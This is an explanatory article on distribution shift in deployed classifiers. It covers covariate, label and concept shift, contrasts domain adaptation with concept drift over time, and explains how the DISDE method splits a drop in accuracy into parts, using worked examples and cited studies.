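# Transfer across domains and drift over time as causes of failure in deployed classifiers

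## What does it mean for new data to be unlike the training set?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or pneumonia or no pneumonia for a chest X-ray. It learns from examples whose classes are known, and people then use it on cases whose classes they do not know. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets in use, and it can make a classifier that did well in development do badly afterwards. The difference can arise because somebody moves the classifier to another hospital, region or camera (domain shift) or because the world changes while the classifier stays where it is (concept drift), and the same few definitions apply to both.

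### One distribution, sampled twice

A classifier receives each case as a set of features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of an email, or a patient's age and blood pressure. These features make up the input, X, and the correct class is the label, Y. Developers collect cases with known labels and split them at random into training data, which they use to fit the model, and a smaller set of held-out test data, which they use to score it. A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so only the held-out score counts as evidence about new cases.

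That evidence depends on the assumption, made by standard methods, that every training, test and future case is drawn independently from the same joint distribution, P(X,Y). This distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and label. For example, it determines how often a 70-year-old man with a certain blood count turns up, and how often such a man has the disease. Statisticians call such cases "i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed. If the assumption holds and a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 held-out cases right, its long-run accuracy is probably within about two percentage points of 90%. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, state the general result in terms of risk, the average penalty for errors. As the sample grows, the risk measured on it converges on the risk over the whole distribution, so a model that minimises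 risk on the sample comes close to minimising it over the distribution. When P(X,Y) in use differs from P(X,Y) in training, that guarantee no longer holds. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define distribution shift as this failure of the i.i.d. assumption between training and test data.

Testing on held-out data does not show how a classifier will perform on data unlike the training set, because the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The company could get blood from sick men fairly easily, since they were already patients, but blood from healthy older men was harder to get, so it asked students on a university campus to donate.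 A classifier could have distinguished the two groups almost perfectly, and would have done as well on held-out samples from the same groups. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking, and the sick and healthy men who would eventually take the test would not differ in those ways.

### Accuracy, precision and AUC

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier labels correctly. It is easy to misread, because if one person in ten has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate. When the two classes are positive and negative, accuracy can also be measured separately on each. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags as positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, which is what a doctor with a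 positive result wants to know.

Most classifiers compute a score and flag every case whose score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also produces more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity, across all thresholds. AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

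### Splitting the distribution

Probability theory allows two ways of writing any joint distribution as a product:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first version, an input arrives and then receives a label. P(X) describes which inputs occur, and P(Y|X) is the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each class for a given input. The rule uses probabilities because labelling in practice is "stochastic", as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) puts it. Two patients with identical records can differ in whether they are ill, since the record leaves out something that matters. In the second version, the label comes first. P(Y) is how common each class is, and P(X|Y) describes what inputs in each class look like.

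Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk to a person who smokes a given amount.

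Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) imagine a classifier that is trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and then used to read binary numbers. Eight of the ten classes no longer appear, but the zeros and ones look the same as before.

In concept shift, the labelling rule P(Y|X) changes, so the same input calls for a different label. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain after the answer has become Inter Miami. The rule can also vary by place. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of names for soft drinks, which differ across the United States.

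Which version of the product is natural depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) restricts covariate shift to cases where the features determine the label, and label shift to cases where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Many later writers drop this condition. Terminology varies in other ways too. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift", and Tamang and colleagues use "concept shift" largely for the appearance of classes that were absent from training.

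### Covariate shift: a harder mix of cases

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of easy cases right, such as sharp photographs, and 70% of hard ones, such as blurred photographs. If 80% of cases are easy in the training data but only 20% are easy in use, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 75%.

Before: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

After: 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 70% = 75%

Accuracy falls by 15 points although the classifier does as well as before on each kind of case. How to interpret the drop depends on why the hard cases are hard. If a blurred photograph leaves real doubt about what it shows, 70% may be the best any classifier could achieve, and accuracy fell only because the photographs got worse. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned a poor rule for blurred images because it saw few of them or because the model is too simple. Storkey illustrates the problem of an overly simple model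 with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line that best fits the whole training range badly misses the region where the new inputs fall. He argues that if a model has P(Y|X) right, a change in P(X) gives no reason to alter any individual prediction.

The example also assumes that the features show whether a case is easy or hard. If the two groups looked identical to the classifier but followed different labelling rules, a new mix of them would change P(Y|X), so it would no longer be a covariate shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists changes in the mix of groups separately, as sub-population shift.

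### Label shift: a disease becomes more common

A disease classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 people with a prevalence of 10%, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy people. It classifies 900 people correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but only half of its 180 flags are correct, a precision of 50%. If prevalence rises to 40%, it flags 360 of the 400 sick people and 60 of the 600 healthy people. Its accuracy is still 90%, but its precision rises to 360 out of 420, or about 86%.

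With π for prevalence, the general formula is

precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

so precision belongs to the classifier and the population together. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had the rare chance to check this against reality. They ran one detector over price records of S&P 500 futures to find the jumps that follow scheduled US economic announcements, and compared each detection with the official calendar. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, where every time window they examined contained an announcement, precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of the month, with a prevalence of 82%, it was 91%. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, where about one window in ten contained an announcement, it was 18%. Anyone who had averaged the first two figures and carried the result over would have expected 95.5%.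 The case is not pure label shift, because the detector caught 90% of the real events on the Federal Reserve's dates and only about two thirds elsewhere. That matters little, though: with 90% sensitivity throughout, the formula would still put precision on the ordinary business days at only about 23%.

Accuracy held steady in the disease example only because sensitivity and specificity were equal. If sensitivity were 80%, the same rise in prevalence would lower accuracy from 89% to 86%. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and scored them on balanced test sets and on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy differed between the two by as much as 18 points. Label shift does not affect AUC, because AUC compares a random positive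 with a random negative and so depends only on P(X|Y), which stays the same under label shift.

There is a wrinkle in the definitions here. A flagged person had a 50% chance of being ill before the rise in prevalence and has an 86% chance after it, so the probability of the label given the evidence has changed, even though the disease looks the same as ever. González and colleagues conclude that label shift generally alters P(Y|X) too. They keep it apart from concept shift by asking about P(X|Y), which survives label shift and does not survive concept shift. (If the features settle the label beyond doubt, P(Y|X) has no room to move, and one and the same change can count as both label shift and covariate shift.)

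### Concept shift: the right answers change

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on a task with two classes. Then the true label flips for a random 10% of cases, while the inputs stay the same. A tenth of the cases it used to get right are now wrong, which leaves 81%. A tenth of the cases it used to get wrong are now right, which adds 1 percentage point and brings the new accuracy to 82%.

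Concept shift changes P(Y|X), the relationship between inputs and labels that a classifier is meant to estimate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" overnight. If the two classes were equally common before the swap, neither P(X) nor P(Y) changes, so tallying the inputs and the class frequencies separately would not reveal it. Without new labels, nobody could tell that anything had happened. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three kinds of shift to adapt to.

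The result depends on the flips being random. Accuracy would have dropped to 80% if they had fallen only on cases the classifier used to get right, and risen to 100% if they had fallen on exactly the cases it used to get wrong.

### What a change in accuracy does and does not reveal

A shift in the data need not lower accuracy. The disease classifier stayed at 90% accuracy when prevalence rose fourfold, and the photograph classifier would gain 15 points if its mix of cases shifted back towards the easy ones. Steady accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the data have stayed the same, and it can hide a large change in how likely a positive result is to be correct.

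A fall in accuracy is also not enough to identify its cause. The flipped labels lowered accuracy from 90% to 82%. The photograph classifier would show the same drop if the share of easy cases fell from 80% to 48%, and so would a disease classifier with a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of about 92.7% if prevalence rose from 10% to 40%. Only the flipped labels change the right answer for a given input. Identifying the cause of an actual drop takes further measurement.

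### Real shifts are mixtures

In practice, the types of shift tend to occur together. A classifier that moves to a new hospital may encounter older patients, more disease among them, and doctors who use a different threshold for diagnosing it. González and colleagues describe a system that tracks opinion about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 the company doubled the maximum length of a tweet, which changed the inputs, while opinion of the politician kept changing for unrelated reasons. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that changes in both factors of the distribution were rarer than changes in only one, and impossible to solve.

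More recent theory covers some mixtures of covariate shift and label shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes the criticism that either shift alone is too narrow for common tasks, and analyses a family that contains both. In this family, the new distribution is the old one with every case reweighted by two factors, one that depends only on the input and one only on the label. Any such change amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse. With two classes, the family includes only changes that multiply the odds of one class against the other by the same amount at every input. Randomly flipping 10% of labels falls outside it, because this leaves even odds unchanged but cuts odds of nine to one roughly in half.

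Even when a change is purely a label shift or purely a covariate shift, the data cannot show which it is without labels from the new setting, according to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023). Suppose that in the disease example the only input is a single test result, and the share of positive results rises from 18% to 42%. Either type of shift could account for this rise exactly. Under label shift, prevalence has risen from 10% to 40% and the test is still right 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, a positive result still carries a 50% chance of disease and a negative one about 1.2%, so prevalence is now about 22% and accuracy about 78%.

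## How does moving to a new domain differ from drifting over time?

How the data came to differ largely determines whether and when anyone can get labels from the new setting. A hospital that buys a classifier developed elsewhere can label a few hundred of its own cases before switching it on. A bank whose fraud classifier has been running for three years cannot prepare this way, because it gets no warning that fraud is about to change. Research on moves between settings is mostly called transfer learning or domain adaptation, and research on change over time is mostly called concept drift. The two fields share less vocabulary than one would expect, given that both study a change in P(X,Y).

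### Domains, tasks and transfer

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) gives the standard definitions for moves between settings. A domain is a feature space together with a distribution of inputs, P(X). A task is a set of possible labels together with a labelling rule, P(Y|X). Transfer learning means using knowledge from a source domain and task to learn better in a target that differs in domain, task or both.

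Pan and Yang use document classification to illustrate how domains and tasks can differ. Two collections in different languages have different feature spaces, while two collections in the same language on different topics share a feature space but have different feature distributions, P(X). The tasks differ if one collection has two classes and the other has ten, or if the labelling rule differs. Their example of a different rule is two collections with very unbalanced classes, which is in effect a label shift.

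This sense of "domain" is narrower than the everyday one. Two hospitals with identical patients but different diagnostic thresholds would share a domain and differ only in task. Many later writers use "domain" to mean the whole setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), for example, uses "source domain" for the distribution of the source data. In that wider sense, domain shift is any difference between the joint distributions of two separate settings.

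What differs between source and target determines which labels a developer needs. In inductive transfer the target task is new, and Pan and Yang require at least some labelled target cases, since unlabelled inputs cannot show what the new rule is. In transductive transfer the task stays the same and only the domain changes. Labels from the source are then enough, provided that some unlabelled target inputs are available during training to show what P(X) looks like there. (The word "transductive" is slippery. Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani (2021) keep it for the stricter case in which the only target documents anyone wants to classify are already at hand during training.)

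Domain adaptation is the usual name for transductive transfer, though its meaning has also broadened. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) lists a supervised version with target labels, an unsupervised version with source data but no target labels, and test-time adaptation, which works without source data or target labels and uses only the trained model and the inputs it receives. All three assume that the target domain stays fixed, whereas continual test-time adaptation allows it to change over time.

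Domain generalization uses no target data. Developers train on several source domains, say five hospitals, and hope that what works in all five will work in a sixth they have never seen. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup as many source datasets and one unseen target.

Transfer learning is a technique developers use, and the failure associated with it is domain shift or, sometimes, negative transfer. Detecting these two problems requires different comparisons. Suppose a classifier scores 95% at its home hospital and 80% at a new one. The 15-point gap measures how much performance fell with the move. Testing for negative transfer requires training a second model on the new hospital's data alone, a baseline that *Strategies for Conceptual Change in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes. Transfer helped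 if that model scores 75%, but hurt if it scores 85%. Transfer can also be a remedy for drift. In *MARLINE*, Du, Minku and Zhou (2025) use data streams from other sources to help a classifier whose own stream is changing.

### Where concept drift came from

The term concept drift goes back at least to Schlimmer and Granger's *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986). They gave the example of a fox that has to revise its idea of prey as a rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. They also pointed out that the conditions that used to predict rain may no longer do so after a volcanic eruption. Their program, STAGGER, kept two weights for each feature. For example, if low air pressure precedes 30% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, low pressure multiplies the odds of rain by 3 (0.3/0.1), and its absence multiplies them by 7/9 (0.7/0.9). STAGGER adjusted these weights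 as each labelled example came in, which let it follow a changing concept.

In a classifier already in use, it is hard to tell whether a single wrong prediction is noise or the beginning of drift. A hospital installing a bought-in classifier does not have this problem, because it already knows that its patients differ from those the classifier was trained on.

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, offered an explanation of why drift happens: the right answer depends on a context that the learner cannot see. Their examples include "mild weather", which means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. In a less whimsical case, a program that balanced work across a cluster of computers could see only the lengths of various queues. Whether a machine was really overloaded also depended on the mix of jobs, and that varied over time.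 With C for the hidden context,

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X), summed over all contexts c

so a new mix of contexts changes P(Y|X), just as a new mix of groups that look identical to the classifier does. Recording the context as a feature would turn this kind of concept shift into a covariate shift.

Early work on concept drift did not separate place from time very sharply. Widmer and Kubat's FLORA programs learned from a window of recent examples and forgot older ones. The version in their 1993 paper, *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking*, shrank the window by a fifth when it detected signs of possible drift, for instance when accuracy over the last 20 examples was below 70% and falling. It also stored old rules in case an old context came back. The contexts in that paper include geography. An agent that travels from the Arctic Circle to the Equator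 needs a new technique for growing palm trees, and to the agent the move looks just like the world changing over time.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, gave the definition that much of the field now uses. Concept drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if, for some input X,

P(X,Y) at t₀ ≠ P(X,Y) at t₁

Real drift is concept shift over time, whether or not P(X) changes too, and virtual drift is covariate shift over time. Gama and colleagues give the example of a classifier that picks out relevant property news for someone looking for an apartment. Virtual drift occurs if a new editor changes the writing style but the same stories remain relevant. Real drift occurs if the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday, so that stories about holiday homes become relevant and stories about ordinary homes stop being relevant, although the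 news has not changed.

In 1993 Widmer and Kubat used "virtual" differently, reserving it for drift that exists in the model rather than in the world, for example because the features leave out something relevant. The cluster's drift would have been virtual in that sense, because it came from leaving out the job mix, but it was real by Gama and colleagues' definition, because P(Y|X) changed. Anyone reading older papers has to check which meaning is intended.

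### Abrupt, incremental, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also follows different patterns. It is abrupt when the change happens all at once, as in Gama and colleagues' example of a chemical plant that replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. It is incremental when the change passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. It is gradual when the old and new states alternate for a while, as when a reader is losing interest in ordinary homes but keeps going back to reading about them. It is recurring when an earlier state returns, as happens in fashion. A one-off anomaly is not drift and requires no adaptation.

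Gradual and incremental drift are easy to mix up. Suppose doctors move the threshold for diagnosing a disease from a blood value of 50 to 60. Halfway through an incremental change, every doctor uses 55, and a classifier with a threshold of 55 is right about everybody. Halfway through a gradual change, half the doctors use 50 and half use 60. The diagnosis for a patient with a value of 57 then depends on the doctor, so no threshold on the blood value can be right every time.

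### Two meanings of "concept drift"

Authors disagree about how much the term "concept drift" covers. Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts*, and Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it broadly as any change in P(X,Y) over time. Others count only a change in P(Y|X). *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses this narrower definition, treating concept drift as concept shift that depends on time. Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, in effect do the same by listing "data drift" and "concept drift" as separate challenges. Gama and colleagues give a broad formal definition, but their abstract describes drift as "primarily" a changed relation between input and target.

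The distinction between real and virtual drift matters because a monitor that checks only the inputs can detect virtual drift but not real drift in which only the labelling rule changes. The right response also differs. Oliveira and colleagues argue that methods built for real drift may suit virtual drift poorly, since virtual drift leaves the true boundaries between the classes unchanged. Specifying "real" or "virtual" each time avoids confusing the two.

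### What people know about a change

The typical cases differ mainly in what the people running the classifier know, and when they learn it.

| | Move to a new domain | Drift over time |
|---|---|---|
| Do people know where the boundary is? | Usually, because they chose to make the move | Usually not; they have to infer it from the stream |
| Can they get target data beforehand? | Often, at least without labels | Rarely, unless the change is scheduled or has happened before |
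| Do labels keep arriving? | Often there are none, or a single batch | Often, after a delay |
| Does the order of cases carry information? | Usually little | Yes; recent cases tend to be the better guide |
| Must the old setting still be served? | Often, though a separate copy of the model can do it | Only if old conditions persist or return |
| What does a missed change cost? | Errors from the first day, which a local test could have prevented | Errors that build up until somebody notices |

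Most rows in the table have exceptions. Gama and colleagues describe a system that repeatedly predicts, later receives the true label, and then updates the model, but they add that the label may come late or never. *Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data* (2020) deals with gradual drift during a period without labels.

*Deep transfer learning for image classification* (2022) says that developers judge transfer only by performance on the target, whereas a learner facing drift must learn the new distribution without forgetting everything it knew about the old one. That distinction seems too strong. The FLORA programs deliberately discarded old examples, on the grounds that these were more likely to describe an outdated context. Whether forgetting is harmful depends on whether the old conditions can return, as they do with winter but not with a scrapped sensor.

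The order of cases is less informative in research than the table suggests. *Supervised Learning from Data Streams* (2022) criticizes some popular stream benchmarks because researchers made them by sorting static datasets, and it names Forest Covertype as an example. Li and colleagues list a forest-cover dataset among their drift benchmarks and attribute its drift to ecological change. But the rows of Forest Covertype represent patches of land in Colorado, so any drift in it comes from differences in location rather than change over time.

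Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 cases a day and its accuracy drops abruptly from 90% to 80%. It makes 100 extra errors a day, or 3,000 in a month if nobody notices. If accuracy instead falls by a tenth of a point each day, the classifier makes one extra error on the first day and two on the second. By day 100, accuracy has also reached 80% and the extra errors total 5,050, although no day looked much worse than the one before.

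### Hard cases

Replacing a hospital's scanner is, for practical purposes, a move to a new domain, because the hospital ordered the scanner, knows the installation date, and can scan some patients on both machines to compare the results. The change still happens in one place at one moment, much like the replaced sensor that Gama and colleagues class as abrupt drift. If the manufacturer instead changed the image-processing software in an unannounced update, the effect on the images might be identical, but the hospital would have a drift problem.

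A product launched country by country can look like a move to a new domain or like drift over time, depending on how the company keeps its records. Suppose a classifier is consistently right 90% of the time in the first country and 80% of the time in the second. As the second country grows to half of all cases, overall accuracy gradually falls from 90% to 85%. A company that tracks only the overall figure might take this for drift and retrain on recent data. Splitting the results by country would show that accuracy is stable in both and that the classifier never handled the second one well. Discarding the first country's older data would be a mistake, because the classifier still has to work there.

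Sources disagree about whether seasonal change is virtual or real drift. Khan and Sadaoui's example of virtual drift is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data, with the relation between inputs and weather unchanged. Widmer and Kubat thought the rules for predicting weather might vary radically with the season, which would make the drift real. Both can be right, because the answer depends on whether the features include the season or a proxy for it. In either case, after the first winter the developers know roughly when the change is coming and have labelled data from last time, whereas most hospitals have less to go on when they buy a classifier.

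Fraud is the clearest case of drift as a separate problem, although here too the sources disagree about the type. Khan and Sadaoui call fraudsters' new tactics virtual drift. *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments* (2007) argues that spammers change the definition of "spam" when they find new ways around a filter. The type depends on the tactic. If criminals start using a payment method that the classifier has never seen, mainly the inputs change, which is virtual drift. But if they learn to imitate small grocery purchases, and the share of fraud among such purchases rises from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the same input carries a different probability of fraud, which is real drift. In both cases, unlike a new hospital's patients, the fraudsters choose their tactics in response to the classifier, so a successful update gives them a reason to change again.

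A classifier that separates photographs from computer-generated images becomes less reliable when a new image generator comes out. If the release is public, this domain shift is unusually easy to handle, because the developers know the date and can generate as many examples as they like, with labels they know are correct. Training on several generators and testing on one left out would be domain generalization. If the makers keep the generator private, there is no release date, and its images just start to appear among the classifier's inputs. The labelling rule may also change, because if the new images are good enough, features that used to mark a picture as almost certainly a photograph no longer do.

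### One problem or two?

Li and colleagues argue for treating domain shift and concept drift as a single problem, which they call "data change". In this view, the data before a drift are a source domain with a time stamp, and the data after it are the target domain. Both fields already use ensembles and regularization (penalties that keep a model from changing or fitting too freely), and continual test-time adaptation is a domain-adaptation method for a target that keeps changing. Pan and Yang had already treated drift as a change of domain in 2010. In their example of a system that locates people indoors from Wi-Fi signals, the target domain can be a new device or a later period. Cabrera Martin and colleagues add that dividing the research into scattered sub-fields with their own terms, benchmarks and assumptions gets in the way of a common theory.

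Moving to a new domain and drifting over time can be treated as the same mathematical problem, since both involve comparing two joint distributions. The reason to distinguish them is the information available in each case. Yang, Cheung and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Drift-Tolerant Transfer Learning in Dynamic Environments*, note that transfer methods built for stationary problems usually do not carry over to settings where drift may occur, because both the target model and the transferred knowledge then have to adapt as the environment changes. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* identifies the core difficulty of drift as telling a random outlier from a genuine change, as Schlimmer and Granger did in 1986.

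The hard cases suggest that the important differences are whether anybody knows the change has happened and whether it is over, rather than whether it occurs across places or over time. A scanner replaced on a known date is a change over time that people can handle as a move to a new domain, while a badly recorded rollout is a series of moves that looks like drift. If nobody knows about a change, somebody has to detect it before adapting the classifier. Once a change is over, developers can collect data for as long as they need, but under continuing drift the examples go out of date while they are collecting them.

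Theory puts a limit on the second difficulty. Widmer and Kubat report results by Helmbold and Long, who measured drift as the probability that two successive rules disagree on a random example. If the rule can change without restriction, say by flipping at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example, no learner can track it. For slow drift, Helmbold and Long found a general algorithm that keeps the probability of error below ε as long as the drift per example is at most a constant times

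ε² / (d × ln(1/ε))

where d measures how complex the possible rules are. Halving the error one is willing to accept therefore cuts the drift that this guarantee allows to less than a quarter.

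## Does the damage come from new inputs or from a changed labelling rule?

The right repair for a fall in accuracy depends on its cause. If only the inputs have changed, the old labels are still correct, and reweighting may be enough. Developers retrain on the old data but weight each case by how common its inputs are in the new setting relative to the old one. If the labelling rule has changed, reweighting still trains the model on outdated labels, so developers need new labels or new features that account for the difference.

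Often the inputs and the labelling rule have both changed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a US e-commerce company whose model for predicting which customers would leave did much worse on those who had joined after a marketing campaign. A later analysis found two types of shift, one of which was a change in the mix of customers. To choose a repair, the company would also need to know how much of the drop in performance each type had caused.

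A variable can shift a long way with little effect on performance if the model hardly uses it, as Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*. Formal tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X), such as those in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), therefore don't show which change caused the damage. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) instead split up the loss of performance itself, using a method they call DISDE, for "distribution shift decomposition".

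### How DISDE splits a drop in accuracy

P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution. The method starts from two conditional risks. R_P(x) is the classifier's average loss on cases with input x under the source's labelling rule, and R_Q(x) is the same average under the target's rule. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, these are error rates. The classifier is the same in both, so any difference between them comes from the labelling rule.

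To compare the two fairly, one has to average them over the same inputs, and R_P(x) has no meaning for an input that never occurs in the source. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, whose density is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the densities of the inputs in source and target. An input gets a high density in S only if it is common in both places. If it is much rarer in one of them, s(x) roughly follows the rarer figure, and if it is missing from one, s(x) is zero.

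The rise in error from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

1. Harder familiar inputs: the average of R_P over S, minus the average of R_P over P
2. Changed rule: the average of R_Q over S, minus the average of R_P over S
3. Unfamiliar inputs: the average of R_Q over Q, minus the average of R_Q over S

The intermediate averages cancel, which leaves the target error minus the source error.

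S is a theoretical construct, so nobody can collect cases from it directly. Cai and colleagues approximate it by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each, the probability that an input x came from the target is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), which is also the weight that turns a sample from P into a sample from S. Samples of unequal size need a correction. Cases from each domain therefore count for more the more they resemble cases from the other. The weighted error rates on labelled cases estimate the two averages over S.

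This example decomposition uses invented numbers. A classifier predicts whether people have jobs. In the source town, it is wrong about 5% of students and 30% of older adults. Students make up 80% of the people there but only 20% in the target town. A large employer has just closed in the target town, which raises the error on older adults to 40% but leaves the error on students at 5%. The shared distribution is half students and half older adults, because 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) is the same for both groups.

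Source rule, source mix: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%

Source rule, shared mix: 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 30% = 17.5%

Target rule, shared mix: 0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 40% = 22.5%

Target rule, target mix: 0.20 × 5% + 0.80 × 40% = 33%

Accuracy falls from 90% to 67%. Of that 23-point drop, 10.5 points come from unfamiliar inputs, 7.5 from inputs that are familiar but harder, and 5 from the changed labelling rule.

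### What to do about each term

Cai and colleagues trained an employment classifier on census data from West Virginia and used it in Maryland, where its accuracy was 61% instead of 70%. If most of the loss had come from harder familiar inputs, Maryland would have had more of the kinds of people the model already often misclassified in West Virginia. Reweighting the West Virginia data to resemble Maryland's population might have been enough. If most of the loss had come from unfamiliar inputs, it would have made sense to survey the groups that were rare in West Virginia. If much of the loss comes from a changed labelling rule, similar people have different chances of being employed in the two states, and the developers need either enough labelled data from Maryland to train a new model or a feature that explains the difference.

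The estimates were 0.8 points for harder familiar inputs, 6.3 for the changed rule and 1.4 for unfamiliar inputs. The standard errors were between about 0.7 and 1 point, so the first figure is hard to tell from zero but the second is not. Cai and colleagues knew what the answer should be because they had created the rule change by leaving education out of the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. When they put education back and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

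Two further experiments changed only the inputs. In the first, the training data contained nobody over 25. The model lost about 17 points on the general population, and the method attributed nearly all of this loss to unfamiliar inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In the second, the training data overrepresented young people but did not exclude older ones. The method attributed 2.0 points of the loss to harder familiar inputs, 0.3 to a changed labelling rule and 5.2 to unfamiliar inputs. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

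The second result shows that the terms do not by themselves determine the remedy. Reweighting the old data was enough, even though unfamiliar inputs accounted for most of the loss, which would seem to call for new data. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The division between inputs and labelling rule is more useful. Reweighting also requires the source to contain at least some cases like the unfamiliar ones, and developers can check this by looking at which features reveal the domain a case comes from.

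### An adaptation method that moved the damage

The same method can explain why a repair fails. FMoW-WILDS is a benchmark of satellite images in which a classifier has to identify how land or a building is used. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of world regions. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a popular domain adaptation method, should suit this problem. Without using target labels, it trains a network to compute features that predict the label on source images but make source and target images hard to tell apart. But earlier researchers had found that it did no better on the target images than ordinary training.

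Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to each network's learned features instead of the raw pixels. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Changed rule | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

As intended, DANN reduced the loss due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But after alignment, the relationship between features and labels differed between the two periods, which added a loss almost as large as that reduction.

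Both networks used the same images and labels, so the change in the labelling rule came from DANN's features. Suppose that 10% of source images and 30% of target images show factories. Any feature that identifies factories well will then be more common in the target, which helps to distinguish the domains. To make the domains indistinguishable, the network has to give factories and some other images similar features. Images with the same feature values will then show factories more often in the target than in the source. Methods that only align the inputs run this risk whenever class frequencies differ between the domains.

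### How common rule changes are in tables

The census experiments show that the method can recognise a rule change that was introduced deliberately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used it to find out how often such changes occur naturally. They worked with tabular data (rows of recorded facts such as age, occupation and hours worked) from the US census and traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations and moved them between states, cities and years. The table lists the seven cases they examined most closely. Its last column, R², measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the target from its accuracy in the source, where 1 is a perfect fit.

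| Prediction task and move | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Whether someone moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
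| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
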